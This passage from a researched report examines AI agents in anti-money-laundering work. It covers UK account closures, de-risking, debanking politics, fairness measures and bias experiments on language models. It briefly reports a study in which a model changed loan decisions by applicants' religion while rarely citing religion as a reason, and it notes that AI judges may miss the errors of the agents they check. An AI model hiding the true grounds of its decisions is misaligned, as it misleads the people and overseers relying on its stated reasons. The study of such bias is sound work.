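Vendors also promise close supervision. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* offers quality control on every case, and says a typical outsourcing firm would sample 5–15%. However, Bretton's quality control uses AI agents as judges, and these may miss the same errors as the agents they check. The best evidence for the vendors' claims would be error rates from their customers' own validation, with wrong closures and wrong escalations counted separately. Bretton's account of Payward describes the validation as intensive but gives no results.

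## Account closures in complaints, reviews and case reports

Customers can't find out that an agent recommended reporting them, but they notice when the bank closes their account. They can complain about closures, and officials can count them, so there is better public evidence on closures than on false reports.

### From a flag to a closed account

Suppose a grocer in Leeds runs a summer stall and makes the same unexplained deposits as the American grocer. Her bank must monitor her account and report her if it suspects money laundering, but suspicion alone doesn't require it to close the account. *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of account closures at 34 banks and payment firms, explains that a firm may keep the account open once it has met its reporting duties.

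| Step | What British law requires | What the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Monitor customers | What raises an alert, and how soon someone looks at it |
| Report | Report suspected laundering | Whether the facts amount to suspicion |
| Suspension | Give the reason unless that is unlawful or a security risk; lift the suspension when the grounds have gone | Whether to block the whole account or only a payment |
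| Closure | Close if the bank can't complete its customer checks, or if the Home Office orders it on immigration grounds | Almost every other closure |
| Warning to other firms | No duty to give one | Whether to record a fraud marker |

Suspending an account can cause most of the harm. If the authorities refuse consent to a payment, a court can extend the usual 31-day hold to as long as 186 days. Banks also cause delays. In the winter of 2020–21, FCA specialists remotely reviewed several online banks that opened accounts quickly but checked customers slowly. Some restricted accounts before fully investigating the activity, so customers had to wait for the investigation to finish. Larger banks told the FCA that, because of the ban on tipping off, they felt able to explain a freeze in almost no financial-crime cases.

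Many closures follow from the bank's own exit policy, which may require closing an account after repeated reports on the customer. Requiring more than one report protects innocent customers only if the agent's mistakes are random. The agent at the invented bank with a million customers wrongly escalates 999 of its 999,000 innocent customers a year. Suppose the bank reports them all and closes the account of anyone it reports two years in a row. If the mistakes were random each year, about one innocent customer would be reported both times and lose their account. But the grocer runs her stall every summer, and an agent that misreads her deposits once will probably misread them again, especially if last year's narrative is in the file. In the worst case, the agent wrongly escalates the same 999 customers both years, and they all lose their accounts.

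Finding another bank may be hard. British firms can record a marker for suspected fraud with Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members share a database. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* explains that the marker doesn't appear on a credit report, so people may apply to several banks before they learn of it, and each rejection can lower their credit score. Some markers are wrong. According to Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, disagreed with TSB in more than half of complaints about the bank's markers in 2018–19 and 2019–20.

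Nine large British banks must offer a basic account to eligible people who can't get an ordinary one. This rule protects people under suspicion least, because concerns about financial crime are among the few grounds on which a bank may refuse a basic account. Businesses have no equivalent right.

### How many customers lose their accounts

The longest series comes from returns that firms file with the FCA. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that retail and wholesale banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 of 2016/17. The number includes fraudsters and money mules as well as innocent people, and someone dropped by two banks presumably counts twice.

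The FCA does not routinely collect the number of accounts that banks close, so nobody can use this series to calculate what share of all closures comes from financial-crime controls. Newspapers and Which? have wrongly described an earlier figure from the series, 408,000, as the number of accounts that banks closed.

A second FCA release adds building societies and covers more of the process:

| | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | Change |
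|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relationships ended over financial crime | 256,176 | 473,556 | +85% |
| Customer relationships refused over financial crime | 385,602 | 1,076,895 | +179% |
| Suspicions that staff reported inside the firm | 924,014 | 1,684,712 | +82% |
| Reports sent to the National Crime Agency | 469,190 | 620,872 | +32% |
| Staff in financial-crime roles | 11,256 | 20,009 | +78% |

Closures grew about as fast as internal suspicions at the firms, and much faster than reports to the authorities. In 2024/25, firms did not report 63% of internal suspicions to the authorities, up from 49% five years earlier. One explanation is that banks increasingly drop customers over suspicions they consider too weak to report. The totals can't confirm this, because they don't link closures to reports, and a rise in fraud could have increased both closures and internal suspicions. If the explanation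 is right, agents could lead to more closures, because they can produce internal suspicions very easily.

Agents did not cause the increase itself. Nearly all of it came before banks started using them in about 2025.

The FCA's 2023 review tried to measure closures of every kind. For the year to June 2023, the middle half of firms reported closing between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal accounts and between 1% and 6.9% of business accounts. Payment firms closed a far larger share than banks did, and the middle half of them reported closing between 2.4% and 44.9% of personal accounts. Many of those accounts were for occasional uses such as sending money abroad, so losing one is often less serious than losing a current account.

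The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that financial crime and dormancy were by far the most common reasons firms gave for closing accounts, but it did not report an overall share. Some firms had counted customers and others accounts, and a few sent figures that implied closing more than 100% of their accounts. When the FCA followed up, staff at several firms read the case files by hand, and the firms had to change the reasons they had given. Some firms had listed large numbers of cases under "other". A bank that tests an agent against its old closure decisions is likely to have the same problem, since the stated reason may not be the real one.

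The data on small businesses are somewhat better. The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2024) found that major banks had closed over 140,000 business accounts, or 2.7% of small business accounts according to PYMNTS. HSBC attributed 34% of its closures to financial crime, according to Leasing Life. Only NatWest, Barclays and Santander listed "risk appetite" as a reason, and it accounted for 4,214 closures. This suggests that few businesses lose their accounts simply because a bank considers their type of customer too risky, although a bank could easily have recorded such a closure under financial crime.

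### What the ombudsman's rulings measure

Complaints to the ombudsman about account closures rose from 2,281 in 2020/21 to 3,858 in 2023/24, and Which? reports about 4,000 for 2024/25. The ombudsman sided with the customer in 36% of cases in 2023/24, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reports that 705 of the 3,858 complaints, about 18%, concerned "restricted" closures. This category covers financial crime and money laundering but also complaints from politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and their families), so financial crime accounts for a smaller share.

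Banks and building societies ended about 421,000 relationships over financial crime that year, roughly 600 for each restricted complaint. A launderer has little reason to ask an official to examine the case, and an innocent customer may not know about the ombudsman or may have opened an account elsewhere. It therefore does not follow that the customers who did not complain were guilty, or that banks wronged 36% of them.

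The ombudsman decides whether the bank treated the customer fairly, not whether the customer is guilty. A guilty customer can therefore win because the bank gave too little notice, and the ombudsman can reject an innocent customer's complaint if the bank's suspicion was reasonable when it acted. Still, the ombudsman is one of the few outsiders who can see the confidential part of the file, and it can order a bank to pay compensation or reopen the account. A bank that uses agents could learn a lot from the cases it loses, particularly if it checks what the agent wrote in each one.

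### Two customers under suspicion

In 2006 and 2007, HSBC's private bank held up four transfers by Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, and reported him on suspicion of money laundering. The British authorities soon consented to the largest transfer. The bank told Shah only that it was complying with its legal duties. A former employee who was waiting for one of the payments told the Zimbabwean authorities that Shah was under suspicion, and they seized his investments. Shah sued the bank for the loss, which he put at over $300 million. In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), the High Court dismissed his claim because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected him. The court did not find that he had laundered money, and did not need to decide, because a sincere suspicion protects the bank even when it is mistaken.

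That defence depends on a person's state of mind. If an agent writes the suspicion and an officer approves it after reading it for a minute, a court would have to decide whether anyone at the bank suspected the customer.

In the second case, HSBC told Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014 that it would close the mosque's account because it no longer fitted the bank's risk appetite. The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, listed it under terrorism. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, apologised in the High Court, accepted that the allegation was false and paid £10,000 in damages. HSBC had not given the listing as its reason, so it is unclear whether the listing led to the closure.

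An agent that looked up the mosque in World-Check before 2017 could have cited the entry accurately and still repeated a false accusation. Any bank that searched the database for the mosque would have found the same entry.

### Dropping whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes avoid a whole type of customer, a practice called de-risking. This also harms people who never had an account at the bank. If a bank drops a money-transfer company, migrants may have to pay more to send wages home or use an informal dealer. If a charity loses its account, its aid may not arrive. For individuals, the FCA lists lost access to wages and everyday payments. The bank sees almost none of this harm when it decides whether to keep a customer.

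The US Treasury's April 2023 strategy on de-risking identified small money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries and foreign banks that do little business with American ones as the customers most affected. It concluded that the main reason was profit, because checking these customers costs more than they bring in. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates EU supervisors, described similar problems in 2022, including for asylum seekers. Its 2023 guidelines tell banks to assess customers individually before they refuse or drop them. Neither body produced a count of closed accounts that could be compared with the British figures.

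Britain's FCA found in 2024 that banks often refused or dropped customers over "non-specific financial crime concerns", such as a general worry about a line of business. Several banks said they would accept adult entertainment companies in principle, but the regulator saw some of them turn such companies away. Charities said some banks wanted all of a charity's signatories to come to a branch together whenever one of them changed, and one charity had more than 100 trustees. These charities weren't under suspicion, but a bank must close an account if it can't complete its checks.

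According to the FCA returns, banks and building societies had about 578,000 customers they considered high-risk (not counting politically exposed persons) at the end of 2024/25, a quarter fewer than a year earlier. They also took on only about half as many new high-risk customers as in the previous year. They may have been de-risking by avoiding such customers, or they may just have changed how they classify them.

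### The fight over debanking

The political argument is mostly about a different kind of closure, where a bank objects to the customer's opinions. In Britain it began in 2023, when Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. The FCA's review that year found no case in which a firm had closed an account mainly because of the customer's opinions. Firms had reported four such cases, but the real reason was behaviour such as racist language towards staff. In its 2024 follow-up, the FCA reached the same conclusion but warned that the firms' records were poor.

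In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It told regulators to stop using reputation risk as a ground for criticising banks and to look for banks that had dropped customers over their beliefs or lawful business. It called for decisions based on an individual, objective assessment of risk. The order also criticised financial-crime monitoring after the Capitol riot, saying the government had encouraged banks to flag payments that mentioned "Trump" or "MAGA", without evidence that the customers had committed a crime.

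The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported in October 2026 that all nine of the largest had policies or practices that may have influenced decisions to refuse or limit services because of customers' political or religious views or lawful business. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). This doesn't contradict the British result, because a policy that may have influenced decisions is much weaker evidence than a closed account with a recorded political reason. The complaint total covers everything the OCC searched, so it doesn't show how many people lost accounts over their views.

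Thiruchelvam (2026) writes in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* that the ability to turn a customer away has become "a political football". Banks that can no longer safely cite risk to their reputation as a reason may cite financial crime more often, since the law still requires them to fight it. An AI agent could easily write the paragraph supporting that reason.

Until April 2026, a British bank could generally close an account with two months' notice and no explanation. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts* (2025) sets out new rules, under which the bank must give 90 days' notice, provide a reason specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and tell the customer about any right to go to the ombudsman. Regulation Tomorrow's *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts* (2026) confirms that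 the rules took effect on 28 April 2026, but DLA Piper's *Payment services and payment accounts* (2025) notes that they treat older contracts differently. Most people opened their accounts before that date, so in late 2026 they have the new protection only if their bank chooses to extend it.

The exceptions cover many of the customers in this report. A bank that can't complete its customer checks doesn't have to give notice. It can also depart from the normal requirements if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" serious crime. The draft required reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the threshold after banks objected that it would be too hard to meet.

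A bank with a vague worry about the grocer must give her three months' notice and a proper explanation, but a bank that suspects her of a serious crime may not have to. Staff who want to close her account quickly therefore have a reason to describe the worry as a suspicion. The grounds must still be reasonable, and the ombudsman can examine them, but few customers get that far. Banks may also find it harder to keep to the secrecy rules. If customers who are not under suspicion normally get a detailed reason, a customer who gets none can guess that the bank suspects her.

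The FCA has not added further duties since. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Finds Banking Delays for Defense SMEs, Not Broad Exclusion* (2026) reports that the FCA's latest review, published in October, found that small defence companies faced slow decisions from banks but not widespread exclusion.

### More closures or fewer

These counts and reviews don't separate the cases that an AI agent handled from the rest, so they don't show whether agents lead to more closures or fewer, and the arguments on both sides are still predictions.

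On the pessimistic view, agents make suspicions easier to write up, which encourages banks to pursue weak ones, much as low reporting costs do in Takáts's model. Each write-up stays in the customer's file for the next reviewer. Agents may also send customers more questions, since asking takes almost no effort. Each unanswered question makes it harder for the bank to complete its checks, and if it can't complete them, it must close the account and needn't give notice.

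A model used by many banks could also make the same mistake about a person at each one. Suppose five banks would each wrongly refuse 10% of innocent applicants. If their mistakes were independent, only one innocent applicant in 100,000 would be refused by all five. If they all used the same model and it always gave the same answer, one in ten would. The actual rate should fall between these two, because banks have different policies and data, and even the most consistent agent that Ahn and colleagues tested changed about one verdict in six between runs. But anyone refused by all five would have no bank left to try, which is far worse than being refused once.

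In the optimistic case, agents prevent account closures by making checks cheaper. Suppose a small charity brings a bank £300 a year and a thorough annual check by a person costs £500. The bank loses money on the charity even if it is certain that the charity is honest. If an agent cuts the cost to £50, the bank can afford to keep the charity as a customer. This would address what the US Treasury considered the main cause of de-risking. It would also let the bank judge customers individually rather than by category, as the European guidelines and the American order both call for.

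Checking is only one of the costs, which weakens this argument. A bank that fears a large fine may still drop the charity, and the agent gives it more reasons to do so. British banks nearly doubled their financial-crime staff in five years, which should have given them more time for individual customers, yet closures rose by 85%. More fraud may explain much of that increase, but the increase is still a reason to doubt that extra capacity to investigate reduces closures by itself.

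Older automation seems to have increased account restrictions in some cases and reduced them in others. Payment firms told the FCA that they relied on automated monitoring and froze accounts when it flagged suspicious transactions, and complaints about frozen accounts grew rapidly in 2019 and early 2020. The FCA then pressed these firms to improve their alerts and make faster decisions, and one of them introduced finer risk scores for its customers. By spring 2022, complaints had clearly fallen. A legal change had also let payment firms release small sums without asking the authorities, so better systems may explain only part of the fall. Some larger banks said that they had reduced freezes and closures by using better technology to screen customers before opening an account. In these cases, the effect on customers depended largely on whether the firm investigated before or after restricting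 the account, and a bank that uses agents will have to make the same choice.

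## Surveys, rulings and experiments on unequal treatment

Counts of closed accounts don't record the customers' ethnicity, nationality or religion. A bank with few false alarms overall could still wrongly flag one group several times as often as another, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

### How neutral rules burden some groups more

AML laws require stricter checks on customers and payments linked to officially listed high-risk countries. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, notes that these lists regularly include countries in Africa and the Middle East. A customer who sends money to her parents in one of these countries will get more questions than one whose parents live nearby. A customer can also show several warning signs at once. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026),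 in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, give the example of international students, whose accounts are new and whose payments often cross borders.

Rules about cash have a similar effect. If migrants own most of the small groceries in a town, alerts for unexplained cash will mostly concern migrants. According to KPMG, the problem can reinforce itself, because religious charities that can't open an account handle more cash, which banks treat as a sign of laundering.

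Sanctions lists contain many Arabic and Russian names. In *Sanctiecontroles*, Van Praag (2024) discusses a case before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about checks on transfers, and points out that Dutch names like Klaas Bakker and Piet Jansen are not on the list. A bank has to hold a payment to someone called Abramovich until it knows which Abramovich it is. Looser matching would have caught more of the Turkish spellings that Huyut tested, but it would also hold up more such payments. Searches for adverse news add to the problem because, as *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) notes, a common name may match thousands of people. In a community where many people share a few surnames, an agent's searches on a customer will return more reports of crimes committed by other people with the same name.

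If analysts used to escalate weak cases more readily when the customer had a foreign name, an agent that learns from those cases will probably do the same. Leaving out ethnicity doesn't solve this. OCBC's money-mule model excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age, country of domicile and where payments come from or go to, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these can act as substitutes for the excluded traits.

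A language model also has associations from its training text, for example between certain names and terrorism. The bank can read and change its own country scores, but it has to test a model to find these associations.

### Three measures of unequal treatment

Suppose a bank has two groups of 100,000 customers each. Group A includes 100 money launderers and group B includes 200. The table shows how the bank's monitoring treats group A and three ways it might treat group B.

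| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same precision and recall | Group B, same flag rate and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 999 | 998 | 1,998 | 999 |
| Flag rate compared with group A | 1 | 1.06 | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms per 1,000 innocent customers | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Precision | 5.7% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
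| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the flags are more accurate for group B because more of its members launder money. If precision and recall are the same instead, the bank wrongly flags twice as many innocent people in group B, but it could still truthfully tell a regulator that its alerts are equally accurate for both groups. An innocent customer should care most about the number of false alarms per innocent customer, since that is her own risk of being wrongly flagged.

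The last column looks fair on the first three measures, but the bank now finds only 30% of the launderers in group B. The equality isn't quite exact either, because

false alarm rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − share who launder)

If two groups have the same flag rate and precision, they also have the same number of false alarms per 1,000 customers. The number per 1,000 innocent customers can match exactly as well only if the true rates of laundering are equal or there are no false alarms. Laundering is so rare that the difference here is tiny (10.00 false alarms per 1,000 innocent customers against 10.01). The main harm from making all three measures match is that the bank misses launderers.

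### Why banks can't fill in the table

A real bank knows whom it flagged, but usually not who was guilty or which group each customer belongs to.

A bank checking for bias has to rely on its analysts to estimate precision, and they may share that bias. Suppose the bank has the same precision and recall in both groups, but its analysts wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent customers flagged in group B and none in group A. Precision will then appear to be 10.4% for group B and 5.7% for group A, and the bank may conclude that it has been too lenient with group B. Outside researchers can't correct the mistake, because the reports are secret.

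Banks often hold no data on ethnicity or religion. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American lending platform, explains that the law prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics, so auditors infer them from names. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the share of the country's Black population living in the customer's neighbourhood is three times the share of its white population living there. The odds that the customer is Black then rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

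Random mistakes in guessing which group customers belong to make a gap between groups look smaller. If the bank wrongly flags 2% of one group and 1% of the other, and each inferred group contains 20% of people from the other, the measured rates will be 1.8% and 1.2%, so the true ratio of 2 will appear as 1.5.

In sanctions screening, the mistakes made when inferring people's group from their surnames aren't random, and they may make the gap between groups look larger than it is. The people this method classifies with the most certainty have the surnames most typical of their group, and they are also the most likely to resemble someone on a sanctions list. The standard American surname tables also count people of Middle Eastern origin as white and don't cover religion, so an audit based on them could miss the groups with the most reason to worry about sanctions checks.

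### What customers report

In 2022 the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, asked people whether they had ever had problems with a bank or other financial institution, such as a refused or closed account or an investigation into their payments. *Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud, 2023) reports that 27% of Muslims said yes, compared with 12% of the general public and 14% of Jews. The poll included extra Muslim and Jewish respondents to make these comparisons possible, but the article doesn't give the sample sizes.

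Many of these problems had little to do with suspected crime. About a third of the people affected were told that their credit score was too low, for example. But among those who had problems with a personal account, 29% of the Muslims and 14% of the general public said the bank had investigated the account over payments to other people. That is roughly 7% of all Muslims surveyed and 1.5% of the public, proportionally a much wider gap than the headline one. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of payments people make, since Muslims with problems were also far more likely to be told that international transactions were restricted.

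Foreign names and countries alone don't explain other results in the survey. Muslims born in the US reported problems nearly three times as often as those born abroad (35% against 12%), and white Muslims three times as often as Arab Muslims (42% against 14%). Name matching should produce roughly the opposite pattern. Chouhoud suggests that American-born Muslims may get into more situations that cause trouble, or may be quicker to recognise unusual treatment. If the second explanation is right, the survey understates immigrants' problems.

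KPMG's Dutch study found that almost one in ten people felt a bank or payment firm had discriminated against them in the previous two years, counting those who weren't sure. People with a non-Western migration background and young people reported this most often, and most of the experiences concerned checks that people found excessive. One man said that his Russian wife had to explain her relationship with a supermarket and prove that a payment was for groceries. But the most common ground was age, which has less to do with money laundering. KPMG stresses that it measured what people felt, not whether the bank had treated them unfairly. *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (Hollander and van Werkhooven, 2025) repeated the survey, and the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) then reported that perceived discrimination had fallen from 6.5% to 4.9%. The 6.5%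 presumably leaves out the people who weren't sure.

The figures for British charities come from surveys with different questions, so nobody can calculate from them how much worse Muslim charities fare than others. In *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities*, Muslim Charities Forum claims that banks had rejected account requests from 68% of Muslim charities and closed the accounts of 42%. Middle East Eye describes the 68% more weakly, as charities that had difficulties opening an account. For charities in general, the forum cites one survey in which 42% had banking difficulties and another in which over 90% had problems within two years. The forum also says that Muslim charities share some of their problems with other charities, according to Civil Society's *Banks told to improve Islamophobia training as Muslim charities report access issues*.

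Self-reports can overstate or understate unequal treatment. A customer who lost an account for an ordinary reason may blame prejudice, and a customer whom the bank secretly reported because of her name can't mention it in a survey because she doesn't know it happened.

### What complaints and supervisors have established

Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, has rejected claims of discrimination. In *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2022-0346* (2022), Rabobank had refused accounts to a customer and her children because of her ties to Panama, which counted as a high-risk country. She argued that this was discrimination by nationality, but the committee found that the bank had adequately explained why it couldn't meet its anti-money-laundering duties. In *Uitspraak 2024-0313* (2024), another customer lost because he presented no facts that showed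 discrimination.

These rulings are weak evidence that Dutch banks treat groups equally. Unequal treatment by a neutral rule shows up when thousands of cases are compared, and a customer knows only their own. In May 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said that discrimination by financial institutions is a common problem and that targeted measures against it are lacking.

In 2024 the Dutch central bank, DNB, found that banks mostly pointed to general measures against discrimination, such as codes of conduct and training, that didn't necessarily concern AML checks. *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026) describes a review of five banks by the AFM, the Dutch conduct supervisor. Managers had first seen discrimination as the behaviour of individual employees, and only later as a possible result of their own decisions and procedures. The AFM warns that discrimination is hard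 to detect because affected customers rarely complain and there are few objective yardsticks, and that AI can adopt existing inequalities and make them worse. The banks largely assessed themselves, though the AFM checked their documents and visited their offices. The review doesn't measure how often any group was flagged.

### A fairness test of money-laundering classifiers

Multerer and colleagues tested three statistical models on about five million simulated transactions. The data didn't include countries, so they assigned each account one based on its bank's name or main currency. They then asked how the flag rate would change if the sender's country were different.

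They split the effect of country into an indirect part, which works through how active the account is, and a direct part, which remains when activity stays the same. They normally regard the direct part as unfair and the indirect part as possibly acceptable.

For the simplest model, switching the sender from the US to another country raised the flag rate by about half in the median case. Almost all of this increase came through account activity. The second model, which analyses the network of payments, depended heavily on the country itself. Switching the sender from the US to Saudi Arabia made a flag more than five times as likely. The model had learned a pattern present in the simulated data, where laundering was also about 4.5 times as common among payments from Saudi Arabia.

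Adding country and account activity to the data raised that second model's F1 score from 0.20 to 0.42. A third model scored 0.56 without the extra data and 0.58 with it, while depending only weakly on country. Multerer and colleagues see the second model's gain as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but at least in this simulation, a bank could have chosen a design that was both the most accurate and among the fairest.

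The split between fair and unfair effects is also debatable, because the law on indirect discrimination covers neutral factors that disadvantage one group more than others. A bank would therefore have to justify the indirect effects too.

### Experiments that change a name or a neighbourhood

The obvious test of an agent is to give it the same AML case twice, changing only the customer's name, nationality or religion, but no such test seems to have been published. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* comes close, since its checks alter a case and run the model again, but the changes it describes are to things like a structuring pattern or a counterparty's risk level rather than to the customer's identity.

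The closest evidence comes from mortgage applications. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a deposit from a named person to a bank statement and asked seven models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". They used ten names for each language. The table shows the percentage of deposits that each model called foreign.

| Model | English names | Spanish and French names | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own script | The same names in Latin letters |
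|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30 | 65 | 100 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 35 | 100 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 40 | 77 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 100 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Across all models, 15.7% of deposits from people with English names counted as foreign, compared with 74.0% when the names were in other languages and written in their own scripts. The rate would probably be lower than 74.0% at an American bank, where records of such deposits normally use Latin letters. The models were also asked what could be foreign, which invites guesses. Even so, the rate was 52.9% for non-English names in Latin letters, and millions of Americans have names like these.

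A mistake like this could lead an agent investigating money laundering to raise a false alarm. If the agent mistook a domestic payment from the grocer's cousin for a foreign one, it might apply the bank's rules on international transfers and mention unexplained foreign income in its report. The differences between models are encouraging, since GPT-5.5 didn't make the mistake with any personal name in Latin letters, but it did with company names, including 80% of the Chinese ones.

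Toles and colleagues reduced the gap between English and other names from 58 to 33 percentage points by having the models rate their confidence and keeping only the deposits with the highest ratings. Tidalwave, a company whose staff co-wrote the paper, helped fund the work.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 real applications from mostly Black, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods. Each model assessed every application twice, once in its original form and once with the same finances but a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. Three of the models rejected the originals more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 rejected 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

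The fourth model, Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. When it rejected both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the altered one. It also chose the vague reason "Other" for 51% of the originals and 8% of the altered versions. An agent that investigates money laundering could likewise report two groups equally often but list more warning signs for one of them, and a bank that compared only the agent's decisions would miss the difference.

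Instructions to be fair didn't reliably help. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it that it was a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. These are small, older models, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright while leaving out basics such as the credit score. Larger models with a full file might rely on the neighbourhood much less.

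Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a shift in the opposite direction. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The unstated effects of race or ethnicity they found also favoured minorities. Their results may differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues because of the models or the way the prompts signalled a person's background, but nobody has compared them directly.

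A bank therefore can't assume it knows whether its agent will be harsher on minorities. Models' associations with names are also mixed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that most of 19 models rated people with Arab names as slightly more intelligent and less angry, but also less compliant and less self-disciplined. These ratings don't measure suspicion of a crime, and judging suspicion may bring up different associations from judging a loan application.

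*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) changed only a person's religion in tasks that included lending, but the study should be ignored for now because the numbers in its results table are labelled "illustrative placeholders".

### Whether real risk justifies the burden

Banks can reply that countries differ in corruption, sanctions and the quality of their controls. A bank that ignored these differences would miss launderers, and the law forbids it to treat a payment from a listed country like any other. If group B really contains twice as many launderers, checking its members more often finds more launderers for the same effort.

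That is a good argument for taking geography into account, but it doesn't justify everything a bank might do with it. Even in group B, 499 out of 500 customers are innocent. Whether the extra burden on them is proportionate depends on how much geography improves detection, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and what happens to customers after they are flagged. It is easy to defend asking a customer about a large transfer to a high-risk country, but much harder to defend freezing her account for weeks over it or asking a Russian customer to prove that she bought groceries.

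The evidence of risk can also be circular. If a bank has always investigated customers of one nationality more thoroughly, it will have found more suspicious cases among them, and the higher count will seem to justify the extra attention.

### What discrimination law covers

European and British law apply this proportionality test to indirect discrimination, the equivalent of disparate impact in American law. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

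The EU's Racial Equality Directive applies this rule to services such as banking, but only for racial or ethnic origin, not nationality or religion. A separate directive on payment accounts forbids banks from discriminating on those grounds against consumers who live legally in the EU. Some countries go further. The Dutch banking association, NVB (2024), recognises that the Dutch equality act prohibits both direct and indirect distinctions.

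In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company cited money-laundering rules when it asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself determine their ethnicity. The ruling makes it difficult to challenge country-based risk scores under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, but a name-matching system that mostly stops people of one ethnic group might be easier to challenge.

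Britain's Equality Act 2010 is broader, since it covers religion and defines race to include nationality and national origins. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a practice disadvantages their group, but not why it does. That ruling would help customers who can't find out how an agent reaches its conclusions. They would still need figures for the whole group, which the bank may not have.

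American customers have much less protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans, not ordinary deposit accounts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop the concept from its lending rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and some state laws still recognise disparate impact. But a customer who loses a deposit account would mostly have to rely on section 1981, a federal law against racial discrimination in contracts, which requires proof of intent and doesn't cover religion. If an agent's training text had led it to treat Arabic names as more suspicious, the customer would have to show that someone at the bank meant to discriminate.

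## Evidence on launderers who adapt and on attacks against agents

People cause some of an agent's errors deliberately. Launderers try to look like ordinary customers, and someone with a grudge may try to frame a customer for laundering. An agent that did well on last year's alerts may therefore do worse on next year's, even if the bank changes nothing.

### Opponents who learn

Launderers can see which payments go through and which accounts the bank freezes. They can try a method with a small sum before risking a large one, and tell others what worked. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021), a survey of detection methods, notes that criminal organisations often switch tactics as soon as a system declines their payments.

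*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models this behaviour formally. The launderer estimates the threshold for freezing an account from the lowest risk score among those frozen so far. The launderer can then change the size, timing or route of payments, or abandon the account, but each change reduces the launderer's payoff more the further it departs from their preferred method. A bank can therefore deter laundering by making evasion less worthwhile, even if it can't make it impossible. Real customers can see a freeze but not the score behind it, so the model gives the launderer more information than a real one would have.

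The best-known adaptation is structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to keep each one below the reporting threshold. Criminals were evading the 1970 American law on cash reports this way by the mid-1980s, and Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023). Banks now generally raise alerts at amounts below the legal threshold of $10,000 and keep those amounts secret. The lower thresholds make structuring harder, but they also flag innocent people like the grocer.

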